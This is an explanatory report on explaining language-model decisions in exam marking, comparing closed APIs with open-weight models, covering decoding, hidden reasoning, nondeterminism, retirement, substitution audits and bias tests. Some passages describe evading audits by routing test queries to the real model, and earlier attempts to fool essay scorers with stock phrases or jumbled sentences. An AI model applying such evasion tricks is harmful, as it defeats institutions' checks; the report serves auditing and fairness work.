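# Explaining decisions made by large language models: closed APIs and open weights in exams and other high-stakes settings

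## What an API and an open-weight model let an institution see

A large language model is a statistical model, trained on an enormous body of text, that predicts how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People can phrase many tasks as text to continue, so exam providers, lenders, employers and public agencies have begun to use the same models to mark essays, assess borrowers and screen applicants. An institution usually either pays a company such as OpenAI to use a closed model or downloads an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and runs it on computers it controls. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how input becomes output. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the institution sends text and receives text back over a connection called an API.

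People may ask an institution why a model gave their essay or application a particular result. How much the institution can find out depends partly on how much of the model it can see. An institution with a downloaded copy can see far more than one using an API, but its advantage in explaining results is smaller because nobody can simply look up the reasons in a file of several hundred billion numbers.

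### From an essay to a score

Essay marking is a convenient example because the output can be a single digit. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open-weight models mark 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, which people had already marked on a scale from 1 to 6. Their shorter instruction told the model it was an expert essay grader and asked for a whole number on that scale. Their longer one supplied the rubric, which describes an essay at each level. The instruction and the essay together form one text, the prompt.

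The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them using the weights, which stay the same from one essay to the next, and produces new lists that reflect the surrounding text. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and they differ for every essay. At the last position, where the score should appear, the final layer yields one number for every token in the model's vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

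$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over all the tokens under consideration.

At this stage the model has produced a probability for each possible next token, and a further rule has to pick one to give a score. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens, and setting it to zero amounts to greedy decoding. Suppose that for some essay the probabilities are 0.15 for "2", 0.45 for "3", 0.38 for "4" and 0.02 for "5". Greedy decoding returns a 3, while sampling from these probabilities would return a 4 in about 38 runs out of 100. Kucia and colleagues set the temperature to zero to avoid this variation, but doing so does not guarantee identical outputs. Williamson, in *Principles of AI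 use in marking*, a working paper that England's qualifications regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, cites experiments in which identical prompts still produced different outputs at zero.

A researcher can also average the possible marks instead of choosing one. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, apply softmax to only the digits of the marking scale and compute the expected score, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, which is 3.27 for the invented essay. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses the same kind of average for GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, and for two open-weight models. Unlike the single mark of 3, the average shows that the essay came nearer to a 4 than to a 2. Williamson warns against treating a probability such as 0.45 as the chance that 3 is the correct mark, because a next-token probability measures how likely a token is to follow in the text,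 which can differ a good deal from how likely the resulting statement is to be true.

The software treats the rubric as more text in the prompt, not as a checklist to work through. That text changes the activations and, through them, the probabilities. The effect can be large. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Kucia and colleagues' longer instruction raised agreement with the human marks from 0.53 to 0.60 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. It also cut the average under-marking from 0.39 of a point to 0.05. On two other collections of essays, where the models gave separate marks for traits such as grammar and organisation, the full rubric usually reduced agreement. A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights, and any explanation of it has to include the exact prompt.

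### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe levels of access to an AI system. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and activations. The paper adds a category of its own, "outside-the-box" access, for records of how the developer built and tested the system. An institution can have either these records or the weights without having the other.

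| Access | What the institution obtains | What that means for one essay |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The text that comes back for any input | The mark, any written comments, and marks for edited versions of the essay |
| Outputs with token probabilities or fine-tuning | Likelihoods of alternative answers, or a version of the model with extra training | How close the essay came to the next mark, or a model adjusted to the institution's own marking |
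| Weights and activations | Every intermediate number, and the ability to change it | Where information about, say, grammar sits, and whether changing it moves the mark |
| Development records | Training data, code, documentation, test results | Whether the exam question or similar marked essays appeared in the training data |

The most basic API gives an institution only what is in the first row of the table. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. The paper uses the word "system" because the procedure may involve filters, hidden instructions or more than one model.

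Some providers also expose token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, a study from June 2025, obtained them from ChatGPT for the few most likely tokens and reports that Google's Gemini exposed none at the time. Access can also vary between a provider's models. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces an error message stating that token probabilities are unavailable for "reasoning models", which write out a chain of thought before they answer. With these models, the probability of a score of 3 depends on the reasoning text as well as the essay, and the provider may hide that text too.

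An institution can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples such as its own marked scripts, without seeing the model's weights. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but a provider can run the training on its own servers and give the customer access only to the result. Casper and colleagues call the most extensive form of this indirect access "de facto white-box" access, where an outsider can run any analysis on a system but cannot copy its parameters.

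An institution can inspect and alter the entire calculation of an open-weight model. Huang and colleagues recorded activations at every layer of 25 such models, at the position where the score would appear, and then altered the activations mid-calculation to see whether the score changed. A customer who receives only text cannot do either. Michaelov and colleagues therefore rule out closed models for research into internal mechanisms. They consider open-weight models suitable "sometimes", because some questions also require the training data or training code.

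Open-weight models often come without their training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that most published models called open source are more accurately described as open-weight. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes DeepSeek-R1 and the Mistral models as open-weight, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, comes with its data and training code. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters do not link back to the texts that shaped them, so an institution cannot work backwards from the weights to the training data.

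Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average and never more than 10. The 14 releases with broader access to data and code averaged 16.07 and never fell below 14. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap arises because the availability of data and code counts towards both the grouping and the score. No open-weight release gave an adequate breakdown of its data by subject domain, and no release of either kind met the criterion on overlap between training data and test material. This overlap matters to an exam provider because an LLM may have trained on last year's question along with model answers to it. With OLMo, the provider could at least search the published data. With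 Llama, it would have to rely on what Meta says, and Meta's later reports lack the breakdown by named source that it published for the first Llama.

Having all of a model's weights, such as the 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, does not by itself explain the model's decisions. Williamson compares four kinds of automated marker and judges that experts can fully interpret how marks arise in only one, an older type that scores a list of features its designers chose. The other three are built on neural networks, and publishing their weights does not change their structure. For the longest writing task, Huang and colleagues could predict the human mark from the activations of all 25 models. But when they adjusted a model's internal "grammar" direction on an essay with damaged grammar, the score moved barely more than when they adjusted the "vocabulary" direction. This suggests that information can be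 present inside a model without separately controlling the mark.

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model's internals auditors need, if any. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the minimum auditors need and as useful evidence of how a system behaves in practice, whereas Casper and colleagues think it is too weak for a rigorous audit.

### What people mean by an explanation

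Williamson takes two definitions from the UK government's framework for regulating AI. Transparency is "the communication of appropriate information about an AI system to relevant people", for instance how, when and for what purpose an institution uses it. Explainability is the extent to which the relevant parties can access, interpret and understand the system's decision-making processes. Williamson uses interpretability more narrowly, to mean the potential for some human expert to understand the model itself and how it generates its outputs. On these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable. Even if nobody can interpret a model, an institution can be quite transparent about it just by telling candidates which model it uses, what for, and with what instructions.

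Other sources define these terms differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, ties explainability to how a system works and interpretability to what its output means for the people who use it. This is nearly the reverse of Ofqual's usage. Hohensinner and colleagues call interpretability a passive property of a model and explainability an active process that produces reasons. Williamson also notes that many researchers reserve "explainable" for models that need a second model, fitted afterwards, to explain them. A contract for an "explainable" marker therefore commits the supplier to rather little unless it specifies a definition.

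"Explanation" causes similar trouble, because people use it for answers to four separate questions:

1. What does the system reward in general?
2. Why did this candidate get this result?
3. What change would have altered the result?
4. Which internal computation produced it?

Answering one of these four questions can leave the others open. Kucia and colleagues found that models often mark grammar more harshly than human raters do, but this general pattern does not establish that any particular candidate lost a mark for grammar. If correcting the spelling and adding a paragraph of evidence would each lift an essay from 3 to 4, neither edit on its own identifies the reason for the 3. A trace of the internal computation might be accurate but expressed in terms that have no counterpart in the rubric. Even all four answers together would not settle whether 3 was a fair mark, which depends on whether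 the marking measures the skill that the exam is supposed to test.

As Williamson observes, nobody can give a complete and faithful account of the thinking behind a human decision, so examiners can't fully describe how they reached a mark either. An exam board does, however, have a trained person who understands the sentences in the script and can return to it with the mark scheme. It seems unreasonable to demand a neuron-by-neuron account of software when no one asks that of an examiner, but the comparison supports using the software only if something else can take over the examiner's part in an appeal.

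### High stakes and an appeal

A setting is high-stakes when the result opens or closes opportunities that a person cannot easily get by another route. A loan, a job, a benefit payment or a university place can all qualify. For exams, Williamson describes an implied social contract in which students submit to standardised testing on the promise that their results will count with employers and universities. If the public loses confidence in the marking, the results lose value even for candidates whose marks were right. The evidence that an institution needs therefore rises with the stakes, and also with the system's influence on the outcome: a model that sets the mark needs stronger support than one that flags human marks for a second look. (Ofqual's rules do not allow AI as the sole marker of the qualifications it regulates.)

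In an invented case outside those rules, an exam provider uses a language model in May 2026 to mark an essay on the six-point scale. The essay gets a 3, and the course the candidate hoped to join requires a 4. In May 2027 she appeals and asks why the essay got a 3.

Suppose the provider kept the essay, the prompt, the model's exact version, the settings and the output. If it used the model through an API, it may no longer be able to run the essay through that version. OpenAI, for example, has announced that on 1 April 2027, a month before this appeal, it will shut down the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025. If the provider downloaded the model and stored a copy, it can repeat the marking, provided it also recorded the software and hardware, since Michaelov and colleagues warn that both can affect the output. It can also see the probability the model gave each score. If these were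 0.45 for a 3 and 0.38 for a 4, as in the earlier example, the candidate would learn that she came close to a 4, but not what in the essay had kept her from it.

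## What is lost when the model is reached through a paid API

The exam provider in the appeal example may lose access to the model it used for marking before the candidate asks about her score of 3. Much of the evidence was never available to the provider, because the model ran on another company's servers in May 2026 and the API returned only a small part of the calculation with the score.

### From the institution to the provider and back

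The institution's software sends the provider a request with the name of a model, the marking prompt, the essay and perhaps some settings. The provider can add its own instructions before the prompt (a system prompt), run the text through a filter, or adjust the rule that picks each token, and the customer may never find out.

Services that offer open-weight models differ in how they run them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, classified 36 services that offered one of two such models. Ten of them ran the model at very low numerical precision, documented a system prompt of their own, or ignored the temperature the customer asked for. The company's researchers had earlier found that one model developer's own service applied a "presence penalty" of about 1.5.

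A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token already in the output, so that a chatbot repeats itself less. In marking, it could change the score. The invented essay has probabilities of 0.45 for a 3 and 0.38 for a 4. If the model writes a comment that mentions "level 3" before it gives the score, a penalty of 1.5 multiplies the weight of "3" by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the 3 has fallen to 0.15 and the 4 has risen to 0.58, so greedy decoding returns a 4.

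The request may also reach a different machine or model from the one the institution expects. A marketplace such as OpenRouter offers the same model from many independent hosts, so two essays sent under one model name can be processed with different settings.

If the model is a reasoning model, it writes its chain of thought next. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives API customers that text. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for all of these tokens but receive only a count and, if they request one, a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, as it stood in November 2026, states that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty reasoning field unless the customer opts in to a summary. A different model writes that summary, and no setting returns the original. The instructions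 given to the summarising model can also change, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to an older generation of Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

An institution might try to get round this by asking the model to explain its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse such requests, and has a refusal category for them called "reasoning_extraction". A marking prompt that asks the model to justify its score is not obviously such a request, but the exam provider can't see Anthropic's exact criteria.

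Both companies can return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer sends back unread when a conversation continues. The exam provider might therefore have the full reasoning behind the 3 in its own files but be unable to read it. (Even readable reasoning may not give the real grounds for a score, as a later section discusses.) The technology does not require this secrecy. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss outputs its raw reasoning on whatever machine runs it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass that text on through one common type of API, but notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer the feature there for now.

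Customers have been losing control as well as information at the last step, where probabilities become a score. Token probabilities were unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models, according to the forum error message mentioned earlier. Anthropic has gone further by removing settings. According to a December 2026 version of its *Model deprecations*, the API release of 21 October 2026 removed temperature and two related controls, and requests that include them now fail. Customers cannot request greedy decoding on that release, so nobody could repeat Kucia and colleagues' temperature-zero experiment on it.

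To estimate the probability of each score, the institution would have to send the same essay many times and count the scores. With 100 runs, an estimated probability of 0.38 for a score of 4 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the institution pays for all 100 runs. Repeated runs do not recover the model's activations, which stay on the provider's servers.

### Why the same essay can get two scores

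Suppose a script scores 3 in 80% of runs and 4 in 20%. Two runs disagree when the first gives a 3 and the second a 4, or the other way round:

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

The two marks differ 32% of the time, even though a 3 is four times as likely as a 4. In general, the chance of disagreement is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is 63% for the closer essay above.

This makes a re-run a poor form of appeal. A candidate who gets one fresh run and keeps the better mark has a one-in-five chance of a 4. With five fresh runs, her chance rises to 67%, although neither the essay nor the marker has changed. The exam provider could instead always take the majority mark from several runs. If it marked this script twice this way, the two results would differ about 19% of the time with three runs each, and about 11% with five. The marks would be more consistent but not necessarily more accurate,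 and five runs cost five times as much as one.

Answers can still vary between runs under greedy decoding, which ought to remove the variation altogether. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and every other setting fixed. On some sets, accuracy differed by as much as 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times on 99.6% of simple navigation puzzles but on only 66.7% of accounting questions. It produced exactly the same text all ten times on fewer than 5% of the accounting questions.

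These models are old, and the gaps may be a different size in current ones. Atil and colleagues also found that agreement was lower for longer outputs. If the pattern holds for marking, a model that returns a single digit should be more consistent than one that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 plus 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

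It was less clear why the order would change between two identical requests until September 2025, when Horace He published an answer in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He showed that the calculations in question don't depend on which part of the graphics processor finishes first, and that a server returns the same answers twice if it receives exactly the same set of requests twice. A common explanation had been that the processor's parts work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order.

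To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the set of requests is never the same. The software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding, so a busy server and a quiet one can compute slightly different logits for the same essay. No text leaks between customers. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference in rounding can change which one comes first, and the model then continues from a different word.

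Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, though all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

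That fix takes more computing time. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. A customer using a closed model depends on the provider to install the fix.

This variation is a regulatory matter for an exam body as well as a technical one, because Ofqual's conditions require assessors to apply the criteria consistently. Williamson notes that older marking engines and neural networks trained only on marked scripts give the same response the same mark every time, but that a marker based on an LLM does "not necessarily" do so.

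### Updates, retirement and withdrawal

A model reached through a paid API may change over a year. Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented an early case in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), finding that GPT-4's accuracy on some tasks differed sharply between March and June of that year. Since then, providers have commonly offered dated versions, which let a customer keep requesting the same model for as long as the provider serves it.

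Using a dated version of a model does not stop the rest of the service from changing. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer called JD42 reported that one type of reasoning summary had stopped arriving. Someone who replied acknowledged that OpenAI's documentation appeared inconsistent about whether the setting should work. The fault was small and may not have affected scores, but an institution that had promised candidates a reasoning summary with each mark would have broken that promise even if its own software had not changed.

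Changes like this undermine last year's validation, which is the evidence that the marks are fit for the institution's use of them. That evidence applies to the whole system that produced the marks, including whatever the provider adds. An institution can look for changes by sending the same few hundred scripts every month and comparing the results, but it first has to know how much the marks vary between runs on the same day. If two runs on the same afternoon give different marks to 5% of the scripts, a 5% difference between January and February is no evidence of an update.

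Retirement is easier to notice, because requests to the old model fail. The two companies' terms in late 2026 were as follows.

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for general models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Recent case | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November |
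| Afterwards | No standard access; some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | No access; the company keeps the weights and hopes to make old models available again |

OpenAI can give less notice than its general rule suggests. Customers using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates itself, while Amazon and Google set their own for the Claude services they run.

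Sixty days is a short time to replace a model that marks exams. The institution has to choose a new model, rewrite the prompt, have people mark a sample of scripts for comparison, and check that the new model treats different groups of candidates alike. Nearly all of last year's evidence concerns the old model, so the institution has to start again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months from the date in its name, little more than one annual exam cycle.

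Fine-tuning does not protect an institution from this, because a fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model shuts down together with the model underneath it. An exam provider may not be able to train a successor either. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. The company also scheduled its services for storing reusable prompts and running evaluations to close on 30 November 2026. An exam provider that kept its marking prompt only in the storage service would need to copy it before the closure, or it could no longer show the candidate what instructions the model had received.

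Access can also end for one customer while the model stays available to others. On 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming software company, because of Cursor's new owner. It proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 76 days' warning. An assessment company that changed hands in the middle of a marking season could lose access in the same way, and it would have no warning from a retirement schedule.

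If Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a candidate's essay a 3 in May 2026 and she appeals in May 2027, the exam provider can no longer send that model anything. It can run the essay through the recommended replacement, but a 4 from the new model would not show that the old one made a mistake, and another 3 would not explain the original mark. Longer contracts and other kinds of hosting can keep a version available for longer, at a price that a later section discusses.

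### Checking which model answers

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might instead run a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant, whether intentionally or not. Substituting a cheaper model saves the provider money, and users can rarely detect the change from a single answer.

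The risk seems greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to official models. Their performance was inconsistent with that of the official versions, and some scored nearly twice as high as the original on a measure of harmful output. An institution that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic avoids these resellers, but it still cannot independently confirm which model produced a given score.

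With open-weight models, outsiders can run such a check, because they can compare a host's answers with the real model. The method in *API-TAIL* needs only the returned text. An auditor feeds each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and works out how surprising each token is, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Call this $s_t$ for the token at position $t$. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect at that position, $H_t$, and the variance around it, $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole answer is

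$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero. Honest hosts use different temperatures, penalties and system prompts, which tend to shift the scores of all their answers together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest host's settings would normally produce, some of the answers probably came from another model.

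On 26 ordinary services, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 7% of audits. The researchers then replaced 10% of the answers with answers from a substitute model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to catch. In one setting, the test never flagged it at a 10% share and flagged it in only 7% of audits at a 25% share. This is a problem for an exam provider, because a swap between neighbouring releases could shift marks slightly without anyone noticing.

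These results come from the company that built the test, and they measure how well it detects mixtures the researchers made, so they are not evidence that any particular host cheats. In the same comparison, an earlier method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught none of the 10% mixtures once it had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The 2025 paper also notes that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the real model. This problem is worse in essay marking, because a one-digit score gives this kind of test almost no data. The auditor would have to send other requests that produce longer answers, and these would look different from the marking requests.

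A failed audit also would not settle an individual appeal, because it would show that a host had probably used another model for some requests, but not whether the candidate's essay was among them. The *API-TAIL* method cannot test a closed model such as GPT-5.1, because the auditor needs the weights.

### What a stored copy restores

If the exam provider had downloaded an open-weight model in May 2026 and kept the files, no one else could retire, withdraw or replace it. The exam provider would control the system prompt, the filters and the decoding rule. It could read the raw reasoning, if the model writes any, and recover the probabilities and activations by running the model on the essay again. Renting the same model from a host would give the exam provider only some of this control and access, because the host still chooses settings that the exam provider may not see. But the exam provider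 could move to another host or download the model.

A stored copy of the model does not guarantee the same score. Popular programs for running models locally also group requests into batches, and Thinking Machines Lab got its 80 different texts from an open-weight model. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its answers did not vary. An exam provider could do the same for appeals, where speed matters less, but the score might still differ from the original if the script was first marked with the faster software. To reproduce the original score exactly, the provider would have to mark every script from the start with software that fixes the order of the sums, and keep that software and the same type of processor along with the model.

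An API customer can also keep good records by storing the exact request, the dated model name, the API release, the complete response and any summary it paid for. In May 2027 these records would prove what the institution sent and what came back, which is enough to uncover a wrong prompt or a score copied into the wrong file. But nobody could use them to change a paragraph and see what the original model would have done.

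The training data remains unknown in either case, unless the developer has published it. Hohensinner and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. A bias in one company's undisclosed data can pass into another company's model this way, and the second company may not know where the bias came from either.

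## Testing a scoring model from its outputs

An exam provider that cannot see inside a model can still send it as many essays as it can afford. The provider can compare the model's scores with those of human markers, change one thing in an essay and have the model score it again, or check whether some groups of candidates get lower marks than they should. These tests need only black-box access, so they work on both closed and downloaded models. A later section covers the debate over whether such tests are enough to justify using a model.

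Before running any of these tests, the provider has to decide what skill or knowledge the marks should reflect, which assessment specialists call the exam's construct. Spelling is part of the construct in a written English exam but not in a teamwork exam, so a marker that ignores spelling is faulty only in the English exam. Williamson compares three kinds of neural-network marker with the older feature-based type, and for all three she lists it as "unknown" whether the marks rest on features that belong to the construct.

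### Agreement with human markers

Most evaluations begin with essays that people have already marked. The model marks them too, and the researcher measures how closely the two sets of marks agree. The share of exact matches is a crude measure, because some matches happen by chance and because giving a 5 to an essay that deserves a 1 is a worse mistake than giving it a 2. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for both:

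$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got mark $i$ from the human and mark $j$ from the model, and $N$ is the number of marks on the scale. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the human and the model each gave every mark as often as they actually did, but assigned the marks to essays at random. The weights $w_{ij}$, which *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives in this form, are zero when the two marks match and grow with the square of the distance between them.

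Suppose a person and a model each mark 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Model gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Human gives 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Human gives 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The two markers differ on 20 essays, always by one mark. A one-mark difference has a weight of 1/4 and a two-mark difference has a weight of 1, so the top of the fraction is 20 × 1/4 = 5. Both gave 25 ones, 50 twos and 25 threes. By chance, 50 essays would differ by one mark and 12.5 would differ by two, so the bottom is 50 × 1/4 + 12.5 × 1 = 25. Kappa is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8.

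*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) gives the conventional labels for kappa, under which 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement and 0.8 or more is "almost perfect". It also includes a warning that kappa depends on how the marks are distributed. Suppose the model again makes 20 one-mark errors, five in each of the same four cells, but 80 of the 100 essays now deserve a 2, ten deserve a 1 and ten deserve a 3. Chance agreement is much higher in this group, so the bottom of the fraction falls to 10 and kappa drops to 0.5, even though the number and size of the errors are the same.

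Two models can also have the same kappa while rewarding different things. The table counts the essays in each cell but does not record which essays they are. If two models each produce the table above and make their 20 errors on different essays, they give different marks to 40 of the 100 essays, and both have a kappa of 0.8. One might be judging the argument while the other mostly responds to length, since longer essays often argue better too. On the American school essays that Kucia and colleagues used, the human marks had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of words. A program that only counted words would agree with those marks quite well. (The strongest of their five models, Llama 3.1 70B, had a correlation of 0.47 with length, so it seems to have relied on length less than the markers did.)

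A related problem arises when a model gives nearly everyone a middling mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that showing a model some marked examples moved its average closer to the human average and bunched its scores together. This can reduce the average error even if the model gets no better at judging quality. In this case, its ranking of the essays still had no detectable relation to the human ranking. According to the paper, agreement with human marks is also weak evidence if the markers themselves cannot rank the essays consistently.

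A model's scores may differ from other models' scores as well as from people's. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found low agreement between models on university essays and suggested that the models apply "divergent latent rubrics". Good published results for two models therefore do not make them interchangeable.

Those results may not carry over to a new exam either. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested an open-weight Gemma model given extra training on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. An earlier version, trained on 120 of these essays, had reached a kappa of 0.83 on the other 360, which answered the same two questions. On 12,100 TOEFL essays answering eight new questions, kappa was 0.70. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because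 these essays are scored only as low, medium or high. Kappa stayed between 0.68 and 0.73 across the eight questions, which is better evidence that the model can score essays on unfamiliar topics.

High agreement therefore shows that a model approximately reproduces human marks on essays like those in the sample. It does not show which features produced the marks or which candidates the errors affect. For this reason, *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) argued that researchers should report kappa together with results from tests on deliberately altered essays.

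### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test gives the model two versions of the same text that differ in one attribute. For example, an exam provider might make two versions of each essay, one with a line saying that the writer attends a private school and one with a line naming a state school, and count how often only one version passes. The test needs no human marks, because the essay is the same in both versions and should get the same result.

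Suppose the provider tests 1,000 pairs. In 960 of them, both versions pass or both fail. The other 40 are discordant, with only the private-school version passing in 30 and only the state-school version passing in 10. The difference in pass rates is (30 − 10)/1,000, or 2 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

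Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. If the school made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tests.

The test uses the split because some discordant pairs would occur even if the school had no effect. As the previous section showed, an identical essay can get two different scores on two runs. This random variation favours each version equally often on average, so it tends to produce a split nearer 20 to 20, for which the statistic is zero. But if mentioning a private school helped weak essays and harmed strong ones, the two effects might cancel out, leaving an equal split although the school had changed many results. Running each version several times would help separate such effects from random variation.

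Whether a result is significant also depends on how many attributes the provider tested. If it tested 50 attributes and none had a real effect, two or three would still be expected to fall below the 5% threshold by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of attributes. This lowers it to 0.1%, and the 30–10 split is no longer significant.

Researchers have used matched pairs on language models for several years. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. Scores were lower when the description mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing school. The order of the prompts in the conversation also affected the scores, which is a reason to send each version in a fresh request.

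The attribute can also be part of the writing. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, score every version out of 10, and instructed the models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

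Informal versions of the essays still scored 1.90 points lower than the originals with Llama and 1.20 lower with Qwen. Non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 and 0.90 points, and grammatical errors lowered them by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant.

Each of these averages comes from only 20 essays, and even a careful rewrite in slang may slightly weaken an essay's argument. Still, a drop of nearly two points is hard to attribute to that alone. An institution could not have discovered the penalty by reading the prompt, which expressly forbade it. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned during training to associate informal writing with poor quality, but their experiment cannot confirm this because they compared only the scores.

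### Changes that should and should not affect the score

Longer lists of edits can test whether an automated marker responds to the right features. Many of the ideas for these edits came from people trying to fool such markers. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) describes earlier attempts that used generic academic phrases, words copied from the question, song lyrics and sentences in jumbled order. Some edits should lower the score, while others should leave it unchanged. For example, shuffling an essay's sentences should lower the score if the marker is meant to assess how well the essay is organised.

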